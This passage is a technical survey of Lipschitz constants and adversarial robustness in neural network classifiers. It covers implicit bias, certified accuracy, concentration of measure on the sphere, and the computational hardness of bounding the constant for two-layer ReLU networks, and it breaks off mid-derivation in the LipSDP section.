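The constant is only loosely related to accuracy under attack. Gradient regularisation and adversarial training led to almost the same constant on CIFAR-10, yet adversarial training doubled the accuracy under attack. For the smaller of two MNIST networks, the strongest setting of TRADES gave the lowest constant, 2.87, and 93.68% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training reached 97.21% with a constant of 8.84. Differences in margin are a likely reason, because the measured constants don't measure the scale of the scores. A network can also become smooth but fit the data less well.

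The numbers are dated, since a ten-step attack is fairly weak by current standards and the best classifiers in Bunzel's comparison are far more robust than these networks. The experiment is still a useful check on the theory because it measured both smoothness and robustness in the same networks.

### Training that misses the robust network

Training may fail to find a smooth network that fits the data, even when one exists. Vardi and colleagues proved that this happens for two-layer ReLU networks. They work on the sphere of radius √d, so the distances here are theirs divided by √d.

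Their robust network resembles the cap network, with one neuron for each of the n data points. If the dot product of any two data points is at most c in absolute value, the network fits all the labels, and only a perturbation longer than (1 − c)/4 can change its sign at a data point. This holds for perturbations in any direction, including off the sphere. For random points, c = 1/2 satisfies the condition with high probability when n is at most a fixed power of d, so the bound is 1/8.

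Under gradient flow with the logistic loss, the proportions of the weights converge to a solution of the first-order conditions for minimizing the sum of the squares of all weights and biases, subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 at every data point. Vardi and colleagues showed that for every such solution, a single small vector z can change the predicted label at every data point, provided that the points are few enough and close enough to perpendicular, and that each label has a fixed share of them. This vector is a multiple of y₁x₁ + … + y_nx_n, and its length is at most a constant times 1/√n. Subtracting z from any data point with label +1 makes the output −1 or less, and adding z to any point with label −1 makes it 1 or more. The output therefore changes by at least 2 over that distance, so the Lipschitz constant on the whole space is at least of order √n.

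An example from the paper makes the mechanism visible. Let the data points be the d coordinate directions, half of them with label +1 and half with label −1, and write u₁, …, u_d for the entries of an input. Two networks that fit the labels exactly are

y₁ReLU(2u₁ − 1) + … + y_dReLU(2u_d − 1) and y₁ReLU(u₁) + … + y_dReLU(u_d).

The network without biases has smaller weights, so it does better on the problem that gradient flow solves. But every data point lies on the kinks of all the other neurons, and a tiny step can switch on thousands of them. With d = 10,000, adding 0.0004 to each of the 5,000 entries that belong to label −1 gives a perturbation of length 0.028. At a data point with label +1, this lowers the output from 1 to 1 − 5,000 × 0.0004 = −1. In the network with biases, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 changes the sign of the output.

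In this case, the network whose data points are easier to attack also has the larger sphere constant. Without biases, the gradient at the point with all entries equal to 0.01 is (y₁, …, y_d). This gradient has length 100 and is entirely tangential because the labels balance, so the sphere constant is 100. With biases, a neuron is active only if its entry exceeds 1/2, and a point in the unit ball has at most three such entries. Each active neuron contributes 2 to a separate entry of the gradient, so the constant is at most 2√3 ≈ 3.5.

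For random points, the theorem covers only small data sets, with n up to about √d/log d. But Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points, with d from 100 to 1,000. A single short perturbation still changed the sign of the output at every point whose margin was close to the minimum, which was at least 92% of the data. The length of the perturbation barely changed as the network's width varied from 100 to 8,000 neurons.

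The theorem covered only training points, and it needed fewer of them than there are dimensions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both limitations for data that fall into clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. If the training set is somewhat larger than the number of clusters, gradient flow reaches a network that classifies new points well, but a perturbation much shorter than the distance between clusters changes how it classifies a new point. The same perturbation works across points and trained networks. A robust two-layer network exists for these data too but, as before, extra width does not make the trained network robust.

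A lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that falls as networks grow removes one obstacle to robustness, but, as Geuchen and colleagues note, it does not show that large networks are robust. Whether training produces a smooth network depends on the training method.

### Certified accuracy

Testing a network with attacks can only overestimate its robustness, since a better attack may exist, whereas certificates can only underestimate it. The certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least ε. No attack of size at most ε can reduce the network's accuracy on the test set below this share.

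For networks with ordinary training, certified accuracy is usually poor, because multiplying the constants of the layers gives a huge bound on L and therefore tiny certificates. Designers of certifiable networks instead build every layer with a constant of at most 1, which makes L at most 1 for the whole network, and then train for large margins. This is the same trade-off as fixing the labels at ±1 and looking for a small L, except that here the constant is bounded and the margin is made large. Many of these networks use orthogonal matrices, which leave all distances unchanged, so the product of the layer constants is much closer to the true value of L.

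For a long time, such networks mostly had 32 million parameters or fewer, and they fit even moderately hard image collections poorly. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters. Their training method moves each orthogonal matrix directly to another orthogonal matrix. They also replaced convolutions, the usual operation for combining neighbouring pixels, with shifts, because they proved that, with wrap-around edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign.

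LipNeXt set new records for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On the full ImageNet, it improved on earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at a Euclidean radius of 1, and its accuracy continued to improve with model size. A change of size 1 can take a single colour value from its minimum to its maximum. If the change is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, each value changes by 0.0026, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

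The main alternative to Lipschitz networks is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote over the classifier's answers. It works with any classifier, but it needs many evaluations, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. Lipschitz networks need one evaluation, and their guarantee is certain, but they exclude some popular components, notably the attention layers of transformers, whose Lipschitz constant is difficult to control.

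### Interpolation and error under attack

The Lipschitz constant is an indirect measure of the error that an attacker can cause. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) bound that error directly for every method that fits noisy data exactly or almost exactly. Their inputs lie in the d-dimensional unit cube, and each label is the value of a smooth function f* plus random noise. An attacker may move a new input X by up to r. The adversarial risk is the expected value of the largest squared difference the attacker can cause between the prediction at the moved input and f*(X).

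Interpolation need not do harm when there is no attacker. Some interpolating methods learn f* as fast as any method can, up to a constant factor. Their predictions follow a good estimate of f* almost everywhere and jump to the noisy labels only in tiny neighbourhoods of the training points. An attacker can exploit these jumps by moving the input onto a training point whose label has a large error. Peng and Yang proved that interpolation adds a term to the best possible risk, of the same order as the expected largest squared noise among the training points within the attacker's reach.

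When r is much smaller than n^(−1/d), this term is about nr^d, which is roughly the chance that an attack of size r can reach a training point. Once r is of order n^(−1/d), the risk no longer tends to 0 as n grows. For somewhat larger r, the risk grows like log(nr^d), so more data increase it. To avoid this added risk at such attack sizes, a method must leave errors of order √(log n) on some training points.

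In their simulations with one input variable, increasing the number of training points from 80 to 300 at r = 0.1 lowered the adversarial error of a standard smoothing method from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised that of an interpolating method from 1.233 to 2.246. They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel consumption of cars from weight and horsepower. Between passes 30 and 1,000 over the training data, its ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, but its error under attack more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042.

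This argument is much weaker in high dimension. With 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, n^(−1/d) is 0.996, almost the full side of the cube. Generic data on the sphere behave similarly. The cap network interpolates pure noise there, but a new random input is so far from every cap that a perturbation of length 0.5 still leaves the output at 0, which is the right prediction for coin-flip labels. Peng and Yang describe a danger that comes from crowded training points, while the conjecture about the sphere constant concerns points that are far apart.

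Bubeck and Sellke had asked how lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant relate to robust generalisation, meaning whether a low error under attack on the training data carries over to new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take up the question for squared error. Let R be the ordinary training error, ρ the size of the attack and σ² the noise level, below which no function can push its expected error on new data. An attack moves the output by at most Lρ, so the training error under attack is at most (√R + Lρ)². The test error under attack is at least σ². The gap between them is therefore at least

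σ² − (√R + Lρ)².

For an interpolating network and coin-flip labels, R = 0 and σ² = 1, so the gap is at least 1 − (Lρ)². If the attacker stays on the sphere, the sphere constant can serve as L. The cap network with ρ = 0.1 then has a training error under attack of at most 0.19 and a gap of at least 0.81. A smaller constant guarantees a larger gap because it lowers the bound on the training error under attack, while the lower bound on the test error is just the noise and doesn't depend on the attacker. A smooth network can memorise noise in a way that withstands attacks on the training points, but this doesn't help it on new data.

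More and colleagues use the gap to derive a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d), the same order that Wu and colleagues had found earlier by a different method for arbitrary data distributions. When they consider only functions with a small error under attack, the bound also depends on ρ. For data sets like CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is barely above 1, so the general bound is of little use there. The gap is large in practice. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave about 93% accuracy on attacked training images and 43.51% on attacked test images. Label noise probably explains little of that difference, since the labels of CIFAR-10 are mostly correct and the bound on the gap can never exceed σ².

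## Why robustness theory uses the sphere and this constant

On a high-dimensional sphere, a function with a small Lipschitz constant has nearly the same value at nearly every point. Because of this effect, called concentration of measure, a limit on the function's steepness also limits the probability that its value at a random point is far from its average. This is the main reason theorists put their data on the sphere and measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the function's maximum steepness.

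### Lévy's inequality

Let x be a uniformly random point of the unit sphere S^(d−1), and let f have sphere constant L and mean m. Lévy's inequality states that for every t > 0,

P(|f(x) − m| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−c d t²/L²),

where c is a positive number that does not depend on f, t or d. Inequalities of this form also hold with the median in place of the mean, as *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere* (2024) notes.

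The inequality comes from isoperimetry, the study of which shapes have the least boundary for their size. In the plane that shape is the disc, and on the sphere it is the cap. A region that expands by a small distance gains area in proportion to its boundary, so a cap grows more slowly than any other region of the same size. *Extremal Lipschitz functions in the deviation inequalities from the mean* (2012) credits this theorem to Lévy and Schmidt.

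In high dimension, even the slowest growth is fast. The squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square is 1/d on average, and a typical coordinate has size 1/√d. For d = 1,000 that is 0.032. Almost all of the sphere therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction one picks as north. If a half-sphere grows past its equator by an arc of length ε, the part of the sphere it still misses is at most

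0.63 exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2),

a bound that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, take from the mathematical literature.

To derive Lévy's inequality, let M be the median of f. The region where f ≤ M covers at least half the sphere, so enlarging it by ε covers everything except the small remainder described above. In the enlarged region, f is at most M + Lε, because every point there is within ε of a point where f ≤ M. Setting ε = t/L bounds the probability that f exceeds M by more than t. The same argument for the region where f ≥ M bounds the probability that f falls below M by more than t.

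When d = 1,000 and L = 1, f can differ by as much as 2 between opposite points. But for t = 0.2, the bound on each side of the median is 0.63 × exp(−999 × 0.04/2) ≈ 1.3 × 10^(−9), so f is within 0.2 of its median on all but about three billionths of the sphere. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, by contrast, the height of a random point is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so only a fifth of the surface has a height within 0.2 of the median.

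### The variance bound

A simpler version of the same fact limits the variance of f over the sphere:

Var f ≤ L²/(d − 1).

The factor d − 1 comes from splitting f into its spherical harmonics (a constant part, a linear part, a quadratic part and so on). For the part of degree j, the average squared length of the tangential gradient is j(j + d − 2) times the variance, and these contributions add up across degrees. The smallest factor for a nonconstant part is d − 1, at j = 1. The average squared tangential gradient of f is therefore at least (d − 1) Var f and at most L², so (d − 1) Var f ≤ L². Linear functions w·x come very close to this limit, with L = ‖w‖ and variance ‖w‖²/d.

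The bound has a striking consequence for classifiers. Suppose f is at least +1 on a fraction q of the sphere and at most −1 on another fraction q. Two independent random points land in opposite regions with probability 2q², and their outputs then differ by at least 2. The variance is half the average squared difference, so it is at least 4q², and therefore

L ≥ 2q√(d − 1).

A continuous function always leaves a gap between the two regions, but the bound approaches √(d − 1) as each region grows to fill half the sphere, which is 31.6 for d = 1,000. A function that gives confident answers of both signs over most of the sphere must therefore be steep, regardless of how many neurons are used to compute it.

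### Why smooth fits exist all the same

The cap network, which gives each data point its own neuron, fits labels of ±1 with a sphere constant of 4.36. For d = 1,000, the variance bound limits the network's variance over the sphere to 0.019, while the labels have variance 1. Both are possible because fitting the labels fixes the network's output only at n points, which have zero area. The caps around these points each cover less than 10^(−360) of the sphere's surface, so even with 10,000 caps the output is 0 practically everywhere.

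A smooth function can thus match any labels on well-separated points by returning to a constant value between them, but the choice of function must depend on where the points are. A function chosen before the data are drawn is extremely unlikely to fit the labels.

With d = 1,000 as before, a fixed function with L = 5 is very unlikely to match the labels of 100 random data points, 50 labeled +1 and 50 labeled −1. If the median of f is 0 or less, an output of +1 deviates from the median by at least 1. This is again the case t/L = 0.2, which has probability at most 1.3 × 10^(−9). To match the labels, all 50 positive points would have to land in that region, which has probability at most about 10^(−444). If the median is positive, the same bound holds for the 50 negative points. By comparison, a discontinuous function equal to −1 on half the sphere and +1 on the other half would match all 100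 labels with probability 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30).

For n points with equally many labels of each kind, the same calculation shows that a function chosen in advance fits all the labels with probability at most exp(−n(d − 1)/(4L²)). Bubeck and Sellke call this step the key insight of their proof. A list of functions with L ≤ 5, chosen in advance, would need on the order of 10^444 entries to have a good chance of containing one that fits the 100 points. Lower bounds on L for networks come from counting how many essentially different functions a network of a given size can compute. If there are too few, none is likely to fit unless L is larger.

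### What the sphere provides

The sphere looks the same in every direction, so the distribution of w·x for a random input x depends only on the length of w. One calculation therefore covers every neuron, and aligning a network's weights with a particular direction gives no advantage, because the data has no favoured direction.

Random points on the sphere are also nearly perpendicular. For d = 1,000, the dot product of two of them is typically about 0.03 in size, and the chance that a million such points include two within distance 1 of each other is below 10^(−50). This separation makes a smooth fit possible.

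Because every input has length 1, a perturbation of 0.1 is the same relative change for all of them, and nobody can make L look small by rescaling the inputs.

Finally, concentration on the sphere is unusually well understood because caps are known to grow the least, among sets of the same volume, when expanded by a given distance. The cube suits pixel values better, but Shafahi and colleagues point out that its slowest-growing shape, if there is one, depends on the shape's volume and on how far it is expanded. Gaussian data behave almost like data on the sphere, with half-spaces in place of caps.

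The lower bounds also apply beyond the sphere. Bubeck and Sellke assume only an inequality of Lévy's form, which they call isoperimetry. It also holds for uniform data on a suitably scaled cube and on some curved surfaces, and their theorem extends to mixtures of such distributions. If the data satisfy only a variance bound, their method gives a lower bound on L of order n√d/p instead of √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. This is weaker when the number of parameters p exceeds n. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the stronger bound for a class of distributions with heavier tails, under an extra condition on the capacity of the model class. The class includes data with independent Laplace coordinates, which Bubeck and Sellke's assumption excludes. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves lower bounds for bounded data without assuming any concentration.

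### Arguments that adversarial examples are unavoidable

Before anyone applied concentration to network size, several groups used it to argue that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points. Yet a gradient search restricted to the inner sphere found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

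Concentration explains how a classifier can make very few errors and still have one close to nearly every point. Let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong. The distance from x to E is a function of x with Lipschitz constant 1, so it is almost the same for nearly all x. It is 0 on E, so the common value must be small unless E is extraordinarily small. For a given error rate, the average distance is largest when E is a cap. In 500 dimensions, this maximum is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and only about 0.23 even for an error rate of one in 10 million. Across three architectures and several sizes of training set, the measured distances were all close to this theoretical maximum.

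The bound applies only to classifiers that make some errors. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network with the activation ψ(t) = t², whose decision boundary they could check exactly. It classified both spheres perfectly when trained on enough data. With only a million training points, it still made no errors on random tests, but its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes.

Shafahi and colleagues proved a version for classes with any bounded density on the sphere. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere, and let V be the highest density of that class relative to the uniform density. A random point of the class is either misclassified already or within an arc of length ε of a point with a different label, except with probability at most

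0.63 V exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

For a class spread evenly over half the sphere, V = 2. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.2, fewer than three points in a billion are exceptions. This bound holds for any shape of decision boundary and any type of classifier.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every space with strong enough concentration. If a classifier misclassifies 1% of inputs, at least half of the space lies close to an error. Applying concentration again to that half shows that almost all of the space lies close to an error. For example, when an input has d independent parts, changing on the order of √d of them turns most inputs into errors.

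These theorems don't rule out the cap network's robustness, for two reasons. The network is robust at the n training points, whereas the theorems concern fresh random inputs. It also outputs 0 almost everywhere, which amounts to giving no label. Shafahi and colleagues list a "don't know" option among the ways around their result, though an attacker can still push an input from a labelled region into the undecided one.

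### Real images

The relevance of this result to photographs depends on V. If a class of images occupies a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, V is enormous and the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues is empty. In the example above, it is already empty at V = 10^9.

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the handwritten digits of MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height quadruples d but adds no variety to the images. They proved that the smallest perturbation that defeats every classifier then doubles, as does the Euclidean length of the image, so high dimension alone does not make a problem harder. In their experiments, networks were far easier to fool on CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image, than on digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of the photographs, which probably corresponds to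 a smaller V.

Gilmer and colleagues tested their explanation on MNIST. They constructed a region that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. A standard trained network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, although errors at that rate could have been about five times as far away.

Later work made this comparison systematic. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched image collections for regions that contain a set percentage of the images but have few others nearby. Such a region is a possible error set for a robust classifier. In most settings, these regions would have permitted far more robustness than the best trained models achieved. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) improved the search by using half-spaces in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm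 Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. This raised the estimate of achievable robustness for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, from about 82% to above 93%. The most robust classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.28% under attack. Nobody knows how to train a classifier with the error regions found in these searches, but the result is good evidence that concentration is not what limits current classifiers.

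Conversely, *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists for some data, most of the probability of at least one class must lie in a very small part of the space. People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, which suggests that natural images have this property.

The same doubt extends to lower bounds on L. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates that MNIST images vary in only slightly more than 10 effective dimensions and ImageNet photographs in about 40. On a unit sphere with d = 40, the bound for t/L = 0.2 is 0.29 on each side, which is a very weak constraint. They add that data on a smaller sphere, of radius r, behave as if the dimension were d/r², so low effective dimension does not settle whether the lower bounds apply. The theorems hold for generic data, so applying them to photographs is an extrapolation.

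### Other measures of smoothness

A steep spot can raise the worst-case constant even if it is far from all the data, so researchers have proposed measures based on averages, typical inputs and the size of the weights. The table compares these measures for four networks with d = 1,000. Three use 10,000 caps. One of these has the wide caps of the cap network, another has narrow caps with neurons 1,000y_i ReLU(x_i·x − 0.999), and the third adds a distant spike, 22,400 ReLU(u·x − 0.999), to the wide caps. The fourth network is the linear function with the shortest weight vector that fits 100 points.

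| Network | Distance from a data point to output 0 | Sphere constant | Root-mean-square tangential gradient | Gradient at a typical input | Sum of \|a_j\| ‖w_j‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide caps | 0.45 | 4.36 | below 10^(−170) | 0 | 100,000 |
| Narrow caps | 0.045 | 44.7 | below 10^(−660) | 0 | 10,000,000 |
| Wide caps and spike | 0.45 | about 1,000 | below 10^(−170) | 0 | 122,400 |
| Linear fit | 0.095 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

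In *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, Dohmatob (2021) argues for the root-mean-square length of the tangential gradient, known as the Sobolev seminorm. It is never larger than the sphere constant. It ignores the spike, which no realistic input will ever hit, but it also ignores what happens at the data points. Narrowing the caps brings the nearest change of answer ten times closer to each data point, yet the seminorm falls because the steep region has shrunk.

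An average therefore cannot yield a lower bound for all networks that fit the data, an objection Bubeck and Sellke make in general terms. The variance bound implies that the average squared gradient is at least (d − 1) Var f, but an interpolating function can have exponentially small variance.

Average steepness does work as a measure for models that cannot be steep only in small regions. A linear function is equally steep everywhere, so its average and maximum steepness are almost equal. Dohmatob proved that every linear model that memorises noisy labels has a Sobolev seminorm of at least order √n. A similar bound, up to logarithmic factors, holds for random-feature models, which have random first-layer weights and train only the output weights. This second bound covers networks whose width is proportional to d, and fits that lie in the natural span of the data, including the least-squares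 fit.

Bombari and colleagues use a random test input. They argue that an attacker chooses the perturbation but not the input, so a maximum over all inputs is stricter than necessary. They still consider the worst perturbation direction at that input, which matters because a random perturbation of the same length typically changes the output about √d times less, or about 32 times less for d = 1,000.

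The gradient at a typical input is a useful measure for studying what training produces. For random features with many more neurons than data points, Bombari and colleagues proved that the sensitivity at a test input is at least of order n^(1/6), however many neurons one adds. The theorem assumes that n is well below d^(3/2) and that the activation has a nonzero average slope. Like the Sobolev seminorm, though, this gradient cannot distinguish wide caps from narrow ones, because a random input almost never lands in either.

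Weight norms are the easiest to compute. The product ‖a‖ · ‖W‖_op and the sum of |a_j| ‖w_j‖ are both upper bounds on L, but neither accounts for which neurons are active together. For the wide caps, the product is about 4,200, roughly a thousand times the true constant. Weight norms also depend on how the function is written. Adding two large neurons that cancel exactly leaves f unchanged but raises both norms. Bubeck and colleagues proved a version of their conjecture with a bound based on ‖W‖_op in place of L, but they describe this as a "much more severe weakening" than replacing the sphere by the whole space.

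Whether a network's size matters can depend on the choice of measure. Bubeck and Sellke point to earlier work on the Barron norm, which is closely related to the sum of |a_j| ‖w_j‖. A two-layer network can have the best possible Barron norm at the smallest possible size, so there is no trade-off between size and this norm.

The sphere constant depends only on the function, and it reflects a steep slope at a data point however small the steep region is. It gives the margin guarantee at every input, and it is required for bounding the chance of fitting random labels with Lévy's inequality. But it also produces false alarms, such as the spike. According to Bubeck and Sellke, it is an open question which other measures of smoothness would force robust networks to be large.

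## Computing and estimating the constant of a given two-layer network

The two-neuron network

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) = |x₁|

is a convenient test for methods that compute a Lipschitz constant. Its weight vectors are e₁ and −e₁, where e₁ = (1, 0, …, 0), its biases are 0 and its output weights are 1. The true constant is 1, on the whole space and on the sphere, yet two of the most common methods give 2.

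### Going through the linear pieces

A ReLU network is linear wherever the set of active neurons stays the same. If A is that set, the gradient there is the sum of a_jw_j over the neurons j in A. On the whole space, the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest such gradient, counting only sets A that occur on some region. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that also covers other norms. For |x₁| there are two regions, each with exactly one neuron active, and their gradients, e₁ and −e₁, both have length 1.

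In a piece with gradient g, the tangential gradient at a point x of the sphere has length √(‖g‖² − (x·g)²), so the piece is steepest where x is closest to perpendicular to g. Computing the slope at this point for every piece that meets the sphere and taking the largest gives T. The sphere constant lies between T and 1.57 T and cannot exceed the whole-space constant. For |x₁|, the slope at x is √(1 − x₁²), which approaches 1 near the equator x₁ = 0, so T = 1. The whole-space constant is also 1, so the sphere constant is exactly 1.

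When the network has biases, it can be hard even to tell whether a piece meets the sphere. It does if its nearest point to the origin is at most 1 away and its farthest point is at least 1 away. The nearest point is easy to find, but finding the farthest means maximising the length of a vector over a region bounded by hyperplanes, which is a hard problem in high dimension, as Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) recall in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*.

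The number of pieces is the larger obstacle. For a fixed dimension d, k neurons divide the space into at most about k^d regions and the sphere into at most about k^(d−1). With 1,000 neurons and d = 3, the sphere has at most 999,002 regions, which a computer can go through quickly. With 100 neurons and d = 10, it can have as many as 3.8 trillion. When d is at least k, all 2^k sets of active neurons can occur, which is about 10^30 sets for 100 neurons.

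### Hardness

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard for two-layer ReLU networks, with Euclidean distance and the whole space as the domain. Their proof uses networks without biases whose weight vectors are linearly independent. For such a network, one can choose the values w_j·x freely, so for every set of neurons, some input activates exactly that set. The constant is therefore the largest length of a sum of any subset of the vectors a_jw_j. The squared length of such a sum is a convex quadratic function of k on/off choices, and maximising such functions is a classic NP-hard problem.

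This result extends to the sphere if the network is given an extra input that does not affect its output. Without biases, every piece is a cone with its tip at the origin, so in the enlarged space every piece comes arbitrarily close to the pole of the new axis. Near that pole, moving along the sphere mostly changes the original inputs, so the slope along the sphere is almost the full gradient. The padded network's Lipschitz constant on the sphere therefore equals the original network's constant on the whole space, and a fast method for computing the former would also give the latter.

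Going through the pieces takes about k^d steps, which is manageable for small d. Froese and colleagues showed that the exponent must grow with d for any method that handles two-layer networks on the whole space, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Under that assumption, going through the pieces is essentially optimal.

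Their proof mixes positive and negative output weights. If all output weights are positive, the network is a convex function, so its minimum is easy to find. Whether its Lipschitz constant is also easier to compute was an open question until several groups answered it independently in 2026. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, proved that the Euclidean problem stays hard on the whole space and on the unit ball, even if every bias is 0 and every output weight is 1. Das and colleagues proved hardness for every ℓp norm with p a rational number strictly between 1 and infinity, and mention another proof by an automated AI pipeline. Because these hard networks need no biases, the argument with the extra input also applies to them.

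The ℓ1 norm, which measures input changes by the sum of their absolute entries, is an exception. Under this norm, the constant is the largest absolute entry of any gradient. For a convex network without biases, one can compute it by adding up the positive entries of the vectors a_jw_j in each coordinate, adding up the negative ones separately, and taking the largest total in absolute value.

The constant is easier to approximate in low dimension. For a convex network without biases, one can pick a direction e and add up the vectors a_jw_j with w_j·e > 0. If e is close to the direction of the longest gradient, this sum is almost as long as that gradient. To come within 1% of the constant, one can try a set of directions such that every unit vector lies within 0.14 of one of them. In three dimensions a few hundred directions are enough, but the number needed grows exponentially with d. Dewasurendra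 and Jayawardhana showed that, under a standard assumption, high accuracy must require more computation as d grows.

With a second hidden layer, even rough approximation becomes intractable. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, studied such networks on the whole space, with ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances. They showed that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Froese and colleagues give a simple argument that approximation within any factor is NP-hard. If the output of a two-layer network goes through one more ReLU, the resulting function has constant 0 when the original output is never positive, and a positive constant otherwise. Any approximation would therefore decide whether the original output is ever positive,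 which is NP-hard. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, cites the 2018 and 2020 results together, but the 2020 result does not apply to two-layer networks.

### Upper bounds from the weights

Every gradient of a two-layer network has the form

s₁a₁w₁ + s₂a₂w₂ + … + s_ka_kw_k,

where s_j is the slope of the activation at neuron j. If the activation has Lipschitz constant 1, every s_j lies between −1 and 1. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

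L ≤ |a₁|‖w₁‖ + … + |a_k|‖w_k‖.

The right-hand side is the path norm. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives the other common bound, the product bound L ≤ ‖a‖ · ‖W‖_op.

For |x₁|, the path norm is 1 + 1 = 2 and the product is √2 · √2 = 2. The path norm is too large because it adds the lengths of two gradients that point in opposite directions and are never active together. The product bound is also too large because the final sum changes fastest when both neurons increase together, but the first layer always gives them opposite inputs.

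Both bounds are quick to compute. The path norm takes one pass through the weights. To find ‖W‖_op, one starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by W and then by its transpose, rescaling each time, until the vector's direction settles. Scaman and Virmaux wrote a program, AutoLip, that does this for every layer of a network and extends the product rule to more general architectures.

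The product bound depends on how the network's weights are scaled. Multiplying w_j and b_j by a positive number and dividing a_j by it leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged but can change ‖a‖ and ‖W‖_op. A good choice is to balance each neuron so that |a_j| = ‖w_j‖. Then ‖a‖² equals the path norm and ‖W‖_op² is at most the path norm, so the product never exceeds the path norm. For the network ReLU(2u − 1) − 2 ReLU(v), whose constant is 2.83, the path norm is 4 and the original product is 4.47. After balancing, ‖a‖ = 2 and ‖W‖_op = √2, so the bound is 2.83, the exact value. But for |x₁|, the neurons are already balanced, and no other scaling brings the product below 2.

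Scaman and Virmaux proposed a sharper bound called SeqLip. For a two-layer ReLU network with one output, it is the length of the longest sum of any subset of the vectors a_jw_j, whether or not the corresponding neurons are ever active together. For |x₁|, the subset sums are 0, e₁, −e₁ and e₁ − e₁ = 0, so the bound is 1. A computer can try all subsets for about 20 neurons. For larger networks, Scaman and Virmaux search for a long sum step by step, and this came within 1% of the maximum wherever they could check. The search can miss the longest sum, so its result is not a guaranteed upper bound. On AlexNet, an early image network with many layers whose true constant is unknown, the search lowered the estimate from 36 million to 5.45 million.

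All of these bounds ignore the biases, so they must hold for every choice of biases. For example, g(t) = ReLU(t) − 3 ReLU(t − 1) has slopes 0, 1 and −2, so its Lipschitz constant is 2. Its second neuron is on only when the first is also on. With a large enough bias, the second neuron would be on alone for some t and the slope there would be −3, so any bound that ignores the biases must be at least 3. The gap is much larger for the cap network with 10,000 data points. Its constant on the sphere is 4.36, but its constant on the whole space is at least about 500, so none of these methods can give a bound below that.

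One can adapt the path norm to the sphere, since a single neuron's Lipschitz constant on the sphere has an exact formula. Write neuron j as α_j ReLU(u_j·x − t_j) with u_j of length 1. If t_j lies between 0 and 1, the neuron contributes |α_j|√(1 − t_j²) instead of |α_j|, and if t_j is 1 or more, it contributes nothing. For the cap network, this lowers the path norm from 100,000 to about 43,600. That is still 10,000 times too large, because the path norm adds up the contributions of caps that do not overlap.

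### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, improves on the product bound by using the fact that a neuron's output cannot move independently of its input. Take two inputs that differ by the vector Δ, and let h_j be the resulting change in the output of neuron j. The neuron's input changes by w_j·Δ. Since the slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, h_j lies between 0 and w_j·Δ, and therefore

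h_j(w_j·Δ − h_j) ≥ 0.

The network's output changes by a·h = a₁h₁ + … + a_kh_k. LipSDP searches for a number L and nonnegative multipliers λ₁, …, λ_k such that

(a·h)² + 2λ₁h₁(w₁·Δ − h₁) + … + 2λ_kh_k(w_k·Δ − h_k) ≤ L²‖Δ‖²

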